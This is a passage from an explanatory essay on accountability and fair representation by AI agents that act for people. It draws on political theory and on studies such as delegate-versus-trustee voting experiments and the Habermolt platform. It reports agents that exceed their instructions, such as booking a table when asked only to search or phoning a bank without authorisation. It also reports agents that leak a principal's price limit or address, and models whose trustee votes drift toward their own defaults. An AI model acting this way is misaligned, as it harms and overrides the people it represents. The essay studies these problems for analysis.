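# AI agents that represent people: keeping them accountable and weighing each person's interests fairly

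## What it means for an AI agent to represent someone and to be accountable

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, such as sending messages, making offers or voting, with limited supervision. Many AI agents only write code or sort files. Others deal with people and companies on someone's behalf, for example by phoning a cable company to argue about a bill, ordering groceries, or answering a stranger's questions about a used car. The person the agent acts for is its principal, and the person, company or other agent it deals with is the counterparty. The provider is the company that develops the agent or runs it for users. Sometimes one company, the developer, trains the underlying model and another, the deployer, builds a product on it. It can then matter a lot which of them did what.

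The counterparty is a newer consideration. Li and Shi point out in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) that most research on agents assumes one user and some tools, so an agent does well by helping whoever is talking to it. When the agent talks to a landlord or a salesman, helping them in the same way hurts its principal.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chi own the three flats in a building with a leaking roof. A contractor offers a patch for $6,000, which would last a few years, or a new roof for $30,000. Ana lives on the top floor, under the leak, and wants the new roof. Ben lives on the ground floor, where the leak has never reached, and has little in savings, so he wants the patch. Chi rents the middle flat to a tenant and would like to put up scaffolding only once. None of them wants to spend evenings haggling, so each sends an AI agent to settle which repair to buy and how to split the cost.

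### Making an absent person present

Most later work on representation starts from *The Concept of Representation* (1967), by the political theorist Hanna Pitkin. On her account, to represent is to make present again. In a later lecture, Pitkin described the core of the idea: somebody or something "not literally present" is still present in a non-literal sense.

That puts two demands on Ben's agent. Ben has to be absent, or he would be bargaining for himself, so the agent needs some room to act. He also has to be present, in the sense that his wishes and interests affect the outcome. Software that only forwards Ben's messages word for word doesn't represent him, and neither does software that settles the roof without regard to him. Between these extremes, political theorists have long argued about whether a representative should be a delegate, who does what people say they want, or a trustee,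 who does what he judges to be in their interest.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* lists seven parts of any act of representation. In the roof dispute, Ben's agent is the representative and Ben is the person represented. The agent puts forward his budget and his preference for the patch. It does so by bargaining, in an exchange of messages, with two other agents as the audience. The seventh part is whatever the process leaves out, which here includes Chi's tenant, who will live under the building work and has no agent.

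Pitkin also separated two institutional sides of representation, authorisation and accountability. Authorisation gives a representative its standing before it acts. Ben authorises his agent when he sets it up, connects his email and tells it not to commit him to more than $3,000. Accountability comes afterwards, when Ben finds out what the agent did and can do something about it. In elections the two are closely linked, since the same voters put politicians in office and vote them out. On Pitkin's analysis, neither contains a standard for how well the representative behaved in between.

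An AI agent can easily represent someone without being accountable to them. *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* (Vogel, 2026) describes an agent that phoned a bank to file a complaint without authorisation. If the bank's staff had logged the complaint as the customer's own, the agent would have represented that customer in practice, even without permission. The philosopher Wendy Salkin uses the term "audience conferral" for cases where a party becomes an informal representative because an audience treats it as one. Salkin was writing about people whom others take to speak for a group, but the idea fits a phone call from software fairly well. Even when a person authorises an agent with great care, they may never learn what it did.

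### Who answers, to whom, for what

"Accountability" is a loose word. Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, complained that it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and he proposed a narrow definition for checking whether a given official was accountable. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

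| Question | Bovens's condition | In the roof dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers? | An actor, either a person or an organisation | Ben's agent, with its provider behind it |
| To whom? | A specific forum that can ask questions and pass judgement | Ben |
| For what? | Conduct, which the actor must explain and justify | The offers the agent made, the facts it disclosed, whether it kept to $3,000 |
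| With what consequences? | Anything from a fine to a ruined reputation or a blocked decision | Ben corrects the agent, drops it, or gets money back from the provider |

The forum can be the principal, as when a parliament questions a minister, but a court or a professional association can also call someone to account without having hired them. The forum also doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. Many ombudsmen have no power to punish anyone but still get people their money back.

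The definition is useful mostly for excluding transparency and consultation. A complete log of every message Ben's agent sent provides transparency, which Bovens considers necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because nobody in particular has to read the log or ask about it. An agent that consults Ben before each offer is taking instructions, which may well be a good idea, but accountability in Bovens's sense concerns conduct that has already happened. He admits that this distinction is thin in practice, since people who expect questions later tend to behave differently now.

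Bovens argues that an actor who cannot face consequences is only passing on information, not being held accountable. This condition is hard to apply to software. A minister can lose office and would mind losing it. A user can delete their agent, but it is far from clear that deletion penalises the agent in a way that would change its conduct beforehand. Strictly, Bovens's actor is a person or an organisation, so the accountable party would be the provider, which would have to explain the agent's conduct.

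Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, want to let software agents take part in accountability themselves, by giving accounts and demanding them from one another. They expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals for which it is accountable, to avoid sanctions. That seems right for an agent whose designers have built penalties into its planning, but it is less obvious for an assistant built on a language model, which may process a threatened sanction like any other text rather than as a penalty to avoid.

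Their survey of the literature does offer a way round the problem, because it lists remedies other than punishment:

- redress, which means putting the error right
- compensation for the harm
- guarantees that the failure will not happen again

None of these requires the agent to be capable of fear. If Ben's agent overcommits him, someone can reopen the deal, the provider can cover his loss, and the developer can change the agent. Accountability probably has to be divided to work, with the agent supplying much of the explanation and a company bearing the consequences. With only the explanation, Ben could document his complaint but would have no remedy.

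Some political scientists put less weight on sanctions. Jane Mansbridge argues that sanctions often fail, and that it can be easier to select a representative who already has their own reasons for doing what you want. Accountability then consists mainly of explanation, ideally in a conversation where both sides ask questions. The idea has some appeal for AI because a developer can shape an agent's behaviour more directly than voters can shape a politician's. But selection works only if Ben can tell which agents are suitable before he relies on one. Mansbridge also gives sanctions a secondary role in her model, for cases where selection goes wrong.

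### Why representatives go astray

Economists call the underlying difficulty the principal-agent problem. The agent has information that the principal lacks (hidden information), the principal cannot see what the agent does (hidden action), and the two have different aims. The harm comes from the combination of these conditions. If Ben and his agent had exactly the same aims, he would not need to watch it, and if he could see and understand everything, he could correct an agent whose aims were different.

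Estate agents are the standard human example. Suppose an agent personally keeps 1.5 per cent of the sale price. Holding out for another $10,000 might take another fortnight of showings and would earn the agent only $150, while most of the money would go to the seller. The agent does better by recommending the first decent offer and moving on to the next house. The seller knows the local market less well and did not hear the agent's call with the buyer, so the seller cannot easily tell whether the advice is good or just convenient for the agent.

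Levitt and Syverson (2008) tested this in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* by comparing estate agents' sales of their own houses with their sales of clients' houses. The agents' own houses sold for 3.7 per cent more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer, after adjusting for the features the data recorded. On a $400,000 house, the price difference is $14,800. The agents' houses may have been nicer in ways the data missed, which would explain some of the price gap, but it is less clear why nicer houses would take longer to sell.

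The problem of hidden information also applies to AI agents, though in an unusual form. Under the law of agency, a human agent owes the principal a duty of loyalty. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt, who argues that this law is difficult to apply to AI agents because it is hard to establish what an AI agent knows and therefore what it should have disclosed. Kolt also finds it hard to define the limits of the agent's authority. For example, a sensible cousin would understand the instruction "Sort out the roof", even though it leaves a great deal unsaid.

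Hidden action is also a problem with AI agents. Ben's agent can exchange two hundred messages with the other agents while he is asleep. Vogel cites a public record, kept by the security firm Manifold, of 59 incidents involving AI agents since July 2025. The median incident took 70 days to come to light, and security controls detected only 11. When EqualAI, the AI governance organisation Vogel runs, put senior executives through a simulated crisis, their mock company's records were not detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent had done.

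The analogy with estate agents needs care when it comes to diverging aims, because software earns no commission. Its provider might, and could build an agent that favours certain sellers. But an agent can also fail its principal when only the counterparty profits. In an example from Li and Shi, a woman selling a car asks $15,000. She tells her agent that she would accept no less than $12,000, and that it must not reveal this or her keenness to sell. The buyer asks for the lowest price, and the agent names $12,000. The buyer then makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of $11,500 in cash. The agent replies that $11,500 works, subject to checking with the seller, and adds that she seems pretty motivated.

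Li and Shi trace such failures to the training that makes language models agreeable to whoever is speaking. Teaching the agent to refuse can create a different problem, because an agent that guards the seller's secrets too strictly may decline to summarise her own notes for her. So a provider with no conflict of interest can still release an agent that represents people badly, and changing how the provider is paid would not fix that.

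### Answerable to one person, fair to several

All of this concerns Ben and his agent. When his agent meets Ana's and Chi's, a separate question is whether the outcome gives each person's interests fair weight. The outcome can still be unfair even if all three agents are properly accountable to the people they represent.

Suppose all three agents are fully accountable to the people they represent. They vote on the repair, Ana's and Chi's agents choose the new roof, and the cost is split equally at $10,000 each. Ben's agent argued against the new roof, reported the result at once and answered all his questions, and Ben accepts that it did everything he asked. He still owes money he does not have. Questioning his agent further won't help, because the problem is a rule that decides by the number of votes alone, even though Ana gets a dry bedroom and Ben goes into debt. He also can't hold Ana's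 agent to account, because he is not its forum in Bovens's terms.

Now suppose the agents agree on the new roof, with Ana paying $16,000, Chi $9,000 and Ben $5,000 in instalments. A neutral mediator might have proposed much the same. But to reach this deal, Ben's agent told the others how much he had in the bank and went $2,000 over his limit. It kept no record, and the provider has nobody he can ask. Ben may be content with the bill, but if the agents bargain over the boiler next year and he gets a bad deal, he won't be able to find out why.

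Better records and a right to question the agent would help Ben only in the second case. In the first, he needs the decision to be made in a different way.

The two concerns can also conflict. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that Parliament was an assembly deliberating for the whole nation, not a congress of ambassadors, each an "agent and advocate, against other agents and advocates". If Ana's agent followed Burke's view and aimed at what was best for the building, Ben might well do better, but Ana could reasonably question whether the agent was still representing her.

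### What such agents do in late 2026

By the middle of 2026, several companies were selling agents that talk to third parties. Li and Shi list Pine AI, Li's employer, which handles phone disputes over bills and subscriptions, and Google's "Ask for Me", which calls small businesses to ask about prices and availability. Meta launched a personal agent named Muse in September. NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026) cites Meta as reporting that people in the United States and Canada created more than 10 million Muse agents in the first month and a half, and that shopping was the most common use. A retired man in Houston used Muse to cancel one subscription by phone and negotiate a lower price on another, saving about $500 a year.

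Orders placed by shopping agents are growing very fast from almost nothing. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which uses data from the company's own merchant network, puts agents' orders between 26 and 30 November at 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season. The average agent order this season was $218, against $98 for direct purchases. Ndidi Oteh, chief executive of the consultancy Accenture Song, says agents still made less than 1 per cent of US purchases on Black Friday and Cyber Monday, but thinks the share could reach 10 per cent next year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption*).

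The failures so far are mostly small. An investor asked an assistant named Instinct to look for open restaurant tables, but it booked one, which cost him a $200 cancellation fee. A Muse user told NPR that his agent gave his home address to a buyer on Facebook Marketplace without permission. Wells Fargo has changed its terms of service so that customers who give an AI agent their login details are solely responsible for anything it does.

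## What counts as representing a person faithfully

The investor whose assistant booked a restaurant table could see at once that it had not represented him, because he had asked only for a search. Most cases are less clear. If Ben's agent writes to his neighbours in politer English than he would use, or gives up a point he would have kept arguing, it isn't obvious whether either difference makes the agent less faithful to him.

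In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) propose a formal way to judge a representative, based mainly on what happens to the people in a decision when the representative takes someone's place. Its resemblance to that person matters only as far as it affects the result.

### The parts of a group decision

In this account, a set of participants, here Ana, Ben and Chi, have to settle on one of many outcomes. Each has preferences over the outcomes, written θ. At each step of the process, the state, x, contains everything that has happened so far, and each participant responds with an action, u, usually something they write. A participant's behaviour, π, gives the probability of each possible action in each state. For example, when someone asks Ben for more than $3,000, he might have a 70 per cent chance of refusing and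 a 30 per cent chance of asking to pay in instalments.

A decision mechanism, τ, takes the current state and everyone's actions and produces the next state. It could be a vote, an auction, or a mediator who reads all the comments and drafts a compromise. The process stops after a fixed number of steps, and the final state is the outcome, ω. Each participant's payoff is a number for how good that outcome is, given their preferences.

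A digital representative is a model whose behaviour, π̃, replaces some or all of the person's real behaviour, π*. For example, Ben could write his own opening statement and leave the replies to his agent. Jarrett and colleagues compare three possible answers to what this replacement must leave unchanged for the representation to be faithful.

### Same words, same step or same payoffs

The most obvious test is that, in every possible state, the agent gives each response with the same probability as the person would. A looser test is that each step has the same effect. For every mechanism under consideration and every permitted way of scoring what follows, one round with the agent must have the same expected score as one round with the person. The loosest test requires only that the participants' expected payoffs from the whole process be the same.

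Jarrett and colleagues prove that passing the same-words test guarantees passing the same-step test, which in turn guarantees passing the same-payoff test. The reverse isn't always true. If nobody's payoff depends on spelling or tone, an agent can spell as it likes and still pass the same-payoff test, but it can fail the same-step test because one of the permitted scores might reward bad spelling. If the list includes every conceivable mechanism and score, only exact copies pass the same-step test.

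Requiring an agent to copy a person's words is too strict. Ben misspells "scaffolding" and apologises too much, and an agent that does neither may still represent him well.

Copying is also too weak, because small differences build up over several rounds. Suppose an agent matches Ben's wording in 99 messages out of 100, but in the other one writes that he can go above $3,000 when he would have written that he can't. The agent would score very high on any measure of text similarity. But the other agents would then respond to an offer Ben never made, and his own agent would have to answer them in a conversation he would never have been in. An exact copy of Ben would avoid this problem and pass all three tests, but nobody can build one.

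Jarrett and colleagues therefore settle on payoffs and define a score:

Representativity(π*, π̃) = max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω) | π*, τ], E[Q(ω) | π̃, τ] )

Here Q assigns each participant a payoff for the final outcome, and E is the expected value, or the average over many runs. L measures the distance between the payoffs with the real people and the payoffs with the representatives. Because the formula takes the maximum, the score is the worst case among the mechanisms and payoff functions considered. The name is a little misleading, since a higher score means worse representation and zero is the best possible score.

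An agent's score also depends on which mechanisms are on the list. A provider's claim that its agent is faithful is not very informative unless the provider specifies which kinds of decision it means.

### One mistake under two rules

Suppose the three owners set up a repair fund, and each names the monthly payment they want everyone to make. Ana wants $40, but her agent reports $60. The other two agents report correctly. The owners might set the payment at the median (the middle figure) or the mean (the average).

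| Ben and Chi want | Rule | Payment if Ana's agent says 40 | Payment if it says 60 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 70 | Median | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 20 and 70 | Mean | 43.3 | 50 | 6.7 |
| 70 and 80 | Median | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 70 and 80 | Mean | 63.3 | 70 | 6.7 |

With three people, a third of the agent's error always carries into the mean. The error's effect on the median depends on what the other two want. If they want 20 and 70, Ana's figure is the middle one, so her agent's mistaken figure becomes the decision. If they want 70 and 80, her real figure and the mistaken one are both below 70, so the median is 70 either way.

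Suppose Ana's payoff falls by one for every dollar between the payment and $40, and her agent is scored only on her payoff. In the case with 70 and 80, the agent scores 0 if the owners are certain to use the median and 6.7 if they might use either rule. In the case with 20 and 70, the worst score is 20.

It sounds odd to call an agent faithful when it has overstated its principal's wishes by half. The payoff test counts the error as harmless because it considers only the outcome of a single decision, so it misses two problems. Ana's neighbours now believe that she would happily pay $60, and they may remember it next year. Ana also can't tell that her agent misquoted her, since her payment came out the same.

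Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, found a similar pattern with real ballots. They used information about real voters to create more than 50,000 simulated ones, had language models vote for them, and compared the results with people's actual choices. In US national elections, with two options, the individual votes matched 84.5 per cent of the time. In the Swiss city of Aarau, where residents chose among many projects for a public budget, the match for individuals in the actual vote was only 5.7 per cent. Yet the list of winning projects matched the human result at 69.9 per cent on average under two proportional rules, which try to give each group of voters its share of the money. That was 31.6 per cent higher than under the simpler rule of funding the most popular projects until the money runs out. Proportional rules tend to fund more projects, which in itself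 raises the match, but most of the advantage remained when the researchers evened out the number of winners.

A town can get roughly the decision it would have made itself even when the model's ballots for its residents are mostly wrong. But a resident whose ballot had nothing to do with her views might reasonably say that the model represented the town and not her.

Errors can also cancel out. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Chen, Huang and Luo, 2025) models an agent that starts with a general idea of what people want, μ, and moves towards the real preference, θ, of the person it represents as she tells it more. On average it reports λθ + (1 − λ)μ, where λ rises from 0 if she tells it nothing to 1 if she tells it everything. Suppose Ana wants to pay $40 and the agent assumes that flat owners typically want to pay $80. If she has told it enough for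 λ to be one half, it will report $60 on average.

Chen and colleagues prove that when two people's agents submit reports that are averaged, the total loss from an unwelcome decision is never lower than if both people had spoken for themselves, but it can be the same. If Ana wants $40, Chi wants $60 and both agents fall back on $50, the average is $50, as it would have been with accurate reports. Together the two agents pass the payoff test, even though neither reported what its principal wants. One person can also gain from another's error. If Chi wants $70, he is better off when Ana's agent says $60 instead of $40, so he has no reason to point out the mistake.

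### Training agents to stand in for real people

Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on data from people in the United Kingdom who were trying to find common ground. In each episode, three to five people saw a divisive political question, such as whether to adopt a universal basic income, and wrote down their opinions. An AI mediator called the Habermas Machine drafted a statement from these opinions. The participants wrote critiques of the draft, and the mediator revised it. The data cover 1,662 episodes and 2,290 people.

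The agents replaced people only in writing the critiques. Each agent saw the question, the person's opinion on it, the draft, and what the same person had written about other questions. The researchers fine-tuned two language models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, by training them further on critiques people had written. They used 1,332 episodes for training and kept 330 for testing, with no person or question in both groups. They used the same two models without fine-tuning as baselines and the real critiques as the upper bound.

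One participant supported some kind of wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The 30-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning generated a response questioning whether there should be such a tax at all. The fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model generated a sentence of approval that would fit a draft on almost any subject. The fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter model generated a response close to what the participant had written, supporting the tax but warning that it should not be severe enough to make people leave.

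The researchers then gave the agents' critiques to the mediator and used another model to predict how much each person would agree with the revised statement. Predicted agreement fell significantly with the untuned agents, but little or not at all with the fine-tuned ones, whether they replaced one person or the whole group.

They also had a much larger model, PaLM 2, compare the revised statements with those based on the real critiques. When an agent replaced just one participant, even the untuned 1-billion model came within 13 per cent of the ceiling. When agents replaced everyone, its shortfall grew to 30 per cent, and the fine-tuned 30-billion model did notably better. Jarrett and colleagues think replacing one person probably has little effect because the mediator tends to disregard outlying critiques. The median in the repair fund works similarly. Ignoring outliers limits the damage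 a bad agent can do, but it presumably also means ignoring a good agent whose principal holds an unusual view.

In one comparison, agents predicted a person's critiques much better when they had seen that person's opinions and critiques on other questions than when they knew only the person's age, region, party and income. Adding these demographic facts to the personal writing made almost no difference.

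The result is encouraging, but the task was fairly easy. Each agent had the person's own opinion on the question under discussion, which Ben's agent will often lack when someone makes it a new offer overnight. Participants also didn't judge the agents' work. Instead, one model predicted their agreement and another compared the statements. The researchers evaluated the agents partly on outcomes but trained them to predict people's words, a standard they consider incomplete. They propose the agents as a tool for simulation, such as trying out a decision procedure before real people use it, and not as substitutes for accountable humans. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a later platform that goes further, with agents that interview people, write opinions for them and choose some of the deliberations they join.

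Another check is to ask the people being represented. Jarrett and colleagues call human endorsement the most solid basis for any notion of a representative. A small study by Fell (2026), *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, gives some reason for caution. Twelve people in the UK helped build agents to express their preferences about home energy. They corrected the agents' descriptions of them and tried the agents on three scenarios. Ten strongly agreed that their agent represented them well.

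Fell then put new scenarios to the people and the agents separately. Agreement on the direction of the answer ranged from full to almost none, depending on the person. Only the people ever chose the neutral option. One proposal would slow electric car charging when renewable power was scarce, and whenever an agent and its principal took opposite sides on it, the agent was in favour and the person against. No participant could have noticed this pattern, because each saw only one agent. Twelve people are too few to show how common the problem is, but the study suggests that a principal's satisfaction is weak evidence that the agent represents them faithfully.

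### Should an agent do what people want or what is good for them?

So far, the standard has been what the person would have done. Suppose Ana negotiates badly and would have paid $70 a month, but her agent gets the payment down to $40. If L counts gaps in both directions, as a measure of discrepancy normally does, this agent gets a worse score than one that negotiates as badly as she does. That seems wrong if the agent is meant to serve Ana's interests, but right if it is meant to stand in for her.

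This is the old disagreement between delegates, who follow their principals' wishes, and trustees, who follow their own judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates the delegate with James Madison and the trustee with Edmund Burke. In his Bristol speech, Burke said that a representative "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices" his judgement "to your opinion". Pitkin connects this with Burke's belief that interests are objective and impersonal. If they are, a well-informed outsider could know Ana's interest better than she does. If her interest is only what she prefers, it is much harder to see what a trustee could know about it that she doesn't, apart from how to get it.

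*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when language models take each role. The study used GPT-4o to invent 100 American voters and had four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) vote on their behalf on 15 policy topics. Ten topics were contested, such as immigration, abortion and the minimum wage. Experts largely agree on the other five, which were cutting carbon emissions, the safety of genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in water and vaccination. Each topic appeared in two opposed wordings, to detect models that tend to agree with any proposal.

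As a delegate, the model predicted how the voter would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how good a yes and a no would be for that voter, on a scale from 0 to 100. In one version, it gave a short-term and a long-term score, which were combined as α × short-term + (1 − α) × long-term, so a low α favours the long term. In another, it scored six successive five-year periods, and each later period was multiplied by a further factor of α. There, a high α favours the long term, because distant years count almost as much as the present.

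Maria, one of the invented voters, is a Republican manager who looks after her elderly parents. As a delegate, Claude predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare. As a trustee, it scored a yes vote 55 for the short term and 70 for the long term, and a no vote 75 for the short term and 50 for the long term. With equal weights, both votes average 62.5. If the long term counts for more than half, Maria's agent votes for universal healthcare.

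To measure bias, the researchers also asked each model how it would vote with no voter in mind. On contested issues, these default votes leaned liberal. The table gives the share of votes on contested issues that matched the model's default.

| Model | As delegate | As trustee, weighted to the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
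| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Average support for more immigration, for example, rose from 59 per cent of the voters to 92 per cent. On the topics where experts agree, trustees usually moved towards the experts. Agreement with the experts rose by 17 percentage points for Claude Sonnet and 4 for Claude Haiku. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75 per cent to nearly 100. GPT-4o mini moved away from the experts on average, mainly because its votes on genetically modified food and tariffs depended on how the question was worded.

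The shift differed widely by party and income. On contested issues, votes for Republican profiles matched the model's default 19 per cent of the time when the agent acted as a delegate and nearly 62 per cent when it acted as a trustee. For Democratic profiles, the rate fell slightly, from 92 to 86 per cent. It rose from 54 to 76 per cent for voters earning under $50,000, and from 73 to 78 per cent for those earning over $100,000.

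Fulay and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which trustees make better-informed decisions on settled questions but are more biased on open ones. The experiment can't quite establish that trustees decide settled questions better, because the models' default votes on those questions almost always agreed with the experts already. (Claude Sonnet was an exception on genetically modified food, where it rejected both wordings.) The trustees may have reasoned their way to the expert view, or they may have fallen back on their defaults for both sets of questions, and those defaults happened to be right on the settled ones. A better test would use topics on which a model's default is mistaken.

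Maria and the other voters are invented, so no real person can say whether either vote was theirs. The delegate votes are predictions, and part of the gap for Republicans could come from delegates that exaggerate how Republicans vote. All four models are also well behind those in use now, but newer models may not drift less, since in each pair the larger model showed the wider gap on contested issues.

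A deeper problem with the trustee's scores is that they measure benefit to the voter. Another invented voter, Margaret, is a Republican in poor health who supports her daughter and grandchildren. As a trustee, GPT-4o favoured a government pension for everyone over 65, because she would need the money. As a delegate, it predicted that she would vote no because she believes in self-reliance. Margaret could know that the pension would help her and still think it wrong. A trustee that overrules her on this point treats her moral view as a mistake about her interests.

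### The case for each role, and the charge of paternalism

The best argument for delegates is that the principal can check them. Ana can compare what she asked for with what her agent did, but she can hardly check a trustee's estimate of her welfare in 25 years. Delegates also preserve disagreement. If all three owners' agents run on one model and act as trustees, they may come to favour the same default, leaving little to negotiate. Fulay and colleagues warn that a general move to trustees could concentrate decision-making power in the companies that provide the models.

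A delegate doesn't have to reduce people to a party label. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) reports an experiment from Brazil's 2022 presidential election in which volunteers chose between pairs of proposals from the two main candidates' programmes. Fine-tuned models predicted unseen choices more accurately than a rule that assumed people always side with the candidate closest to their politics.

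The argument for trustees starts with people's limited time. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, point out that small investors could face hundreds of shareholder proposals a year. When the fund manager Vanguard let investors choose a policy for voting their shares, only 2 per cent of those eligible took part. A delegate can't follow instructions that people haven't given. It can also do damage by following instructions based on a mistake or agreeing with whatever its principal already believes.

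Their proposal lies between the two roles. The agent would begin by voting as the investor would, and might later vote as the investor would with much more time and knowledge. The idea resembles what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called extrapolated volition, meaning the choices people would make and the values they would hold if they knew more, were more rational and had more time to think.

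In the roof dispute, Ben wants the $6,000 patch. If each patch lasts three years, five patches will cost as much as the $30,000 roof and last only 15 years. A better-informed Ben might change his mind, or he might still want the patch because he doesn't have $10,000 now. An agent that guesses which he would choose is acting as a trustee again, and Ben can't easily dispute its guess. Fulay, Demir and colleagues recognize the danger of imposing a single "correct" preference, and suggest that the agent could show people its reasoned conclusions so that they can accept or reject them.

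Critics call the trustee role paternalistic because it overrides people for their own good. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI that aims at human flourishing, asks when a system may resist a user's stated preferences for the sake of longer-term ones. It also asks who has standing to define flourishing, with candidates such as individuals, communities, companies and democratic institutions. The drift towards model defaults makes this a practical concern, since a provider's training choices could end up defining flourishing without anyone having decided that they should.

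The usual reply is to make the role optional. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to promote users' well-being, would let people choose how much an assistant pushes back. The assistant would briefly explain its objections in terms of the user's own goals, and the user could override it or turn the setting down. The paper concedes that opting in does not remove all paternalism. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) makes a related case for assistants with a fiduciary duty, the kind a lawyer owes a client. It describes such an assistant as an adviser who respects the client's autonomy and has no moral authority over them.

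This reply works well for an assistant that talks to its user, but less well for an agent that has just voted for a new roof while Ben was asleep. By the time he reads its reasons, the contractor may have a signed contract. The right to override means little unless the agent raises its objection before it acts, at least when the decision is expensive or hard to undo. The agent could still use a trustee's judgement to warn Ben about the cost of repeated patches, then vote as a delegate once he answers.

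*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports a survey of 289 American adults about 45 everyday and work tasks. In their written answers, respondents were generally willing to let an AI carry out much of a task if they kept oversight, approval or the final decision.

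## How an agent learns a person's views and how the person corrects it

An agent can act as a person would only if it has some record of that person's views. Few people have written their views down, so the agent has to ask, and it will sometimes misunderstand the answer or guess where it has none. *Habermolt* describes in unusual detail how agents learn people's views and how people correct them, because Joseph Low, Oscar Duys and three colleagues opened their platform to the public and analysed how people used it. By May 2026 the platform had 159 agents, 2,404 opinions and 140 deliberations, which are online debates that end in a joint statement.

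### One view's path through Habermolt

One debate on the platform was about whether to ban social media for people under 15. Suppose Chi, who has a 13-year-old daughter, signs up and starts chatting with his agent. Its instructions are to keep messages short, ask one question at a time and learn his values without interrogating him. If Chi mentions that his daughter sleeps badly because of her phone, the agent can save this to its memory, a free-text document that it uses in every debate. Chi can read and edit the document, but the agent decides what to save in it.

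In July 2026, Low and Duys used this debate in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* to illustrate how much questions affect people's answers. A parent who has just answered a question about children's mental health online will lean towards a ban, but the same parent will lean against one if asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. Chi might sincerely give both answers, so the view the agent records could depend on which question it asked.

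His opinion can then enter the debate in two ways. Chi can send the agent to this debate, in which case it first interviews him about the ban. Or he can let the agent choose, and at intervals he has set, it looks through the open debates and joins those where it judges that its memory is good enough to represent him. In that case, Chi may not know that the debate exists.

The opinion is two to four sentences long. Under its instructions, the agent must make a clear claim in the first sentence and give the strongest reason in the second, without hedges such as "however". If the memory gives no clear signal, the agent is supposed to write that it has no clear position. These rules should prevent bland summaries of both sides, but they suit Chi badly if he is torn. The agent also ranks the joint statements proposed by other agents and can propose one itself.

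Once a week, Chi gets an email about something his agent has done. A separate language model checks each action he hasn't reviewed against his stored memory and estimates the risk that it misrepresents him. The riskiest action goes at the top of the email, with a link to a page where he can edit the opinion, ask the agent to rewrite it or withdraw it. The platform recalculates the group's result as soon as he makes a change. Debates have no rounds and no automatic end, so he can make changes months later.

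This check can't catch a mistake in the memory itself. If the agent asked Chi a leading question and wrongly recorded that he wants a ban, an opinion in favour of a ban will match the memory and look safe.

### Agents' opinions resemble one another

To see whether agents were expressing different people's views, the Habermolt team measured how similar the opinions within each debate were. They used cosine similarity, which compares two texts after a program has turned each into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Texts with the same meaning score close to 1, and those with less in common score lower.

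| How the opinion was produced | Mean similarity | Number of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| By an agent on Habermolt, from memory | 0.745 | 766 |
| By an agent hosted elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In the most extreme debate, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote from memory began with "Technical safety governance is". All but one of the agents had a memory that the team counted as substantial, but the threshold was only 200 characters, or about two sentences.

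People ran the agents hosted elsewhere themselves and connected them to the platform. These agents could use other language models and presumably had longer profiles. If the sameness came from one model's tendencies, a mixture of models should have reduced it, but it didn't. Among opinions written from memory, longer profiles went with slightly less distinctive opinions (the correlation between profile length and similarity to the other opinions was +0.15). That correlation is weak, and people with long profiles may have more in common.

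Similarity is only an indirect sign of misrepresentation. If 50 parents all want a ban, 50 accurate opinions will look much alike. A platform that gave each user an opinion at random would score very well on diversity without representing anyone. The measure also depends on wording, so an instruction to open every opinion with a clear claim may well make the openings alike.

The lower figure for topic interviews is more informative, but it comes from just 33 opinions. The people they represent had chosen to be interviewed and may already have had more distinctive views. *Habermolt* argues that differences between users can't fully explain the lower figure, but that claim seems too strong without random assignment. A better test would have the agent write two opinions for the same person, one from memory and one after an interview, and ask the person which they would sign.

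Fell's co-design study has more direct evidence, because it compared each agent with the person it stood for. The agents' answers varied much less than the people's. All the agents supported a social tariff, meaning cheaper energy for households that struggle with bills, but not all the people did. On numerical questions, the agents' answers clustered around the middle of the scale, while the people's varied widely. The agents did best on questions where the people mostly agreed, which is where a description of the individual matters least.

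Debate between agents may make this worse. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), a critique of language models as stand-ins for citizens, cites evidence that simulated deliberation tends to pull opinions towards a model's baseline perspective. If so, Chi's agent could start with his view and move away from it over several rounds.

### How well an agent can predict one person

Researchers can also test an agent by asking it and the person it represents the same question. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) did this with 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. Each person talked to an AI voice interviewer for about two hours about their life and opinions, completed several surveys, and repeated them two weeks later. The researchers first simulated the participants with GPT-4o and have since repeated the work with Claude Opus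 5.5. The figures here come from the Claude Opus 5.5 simulations.

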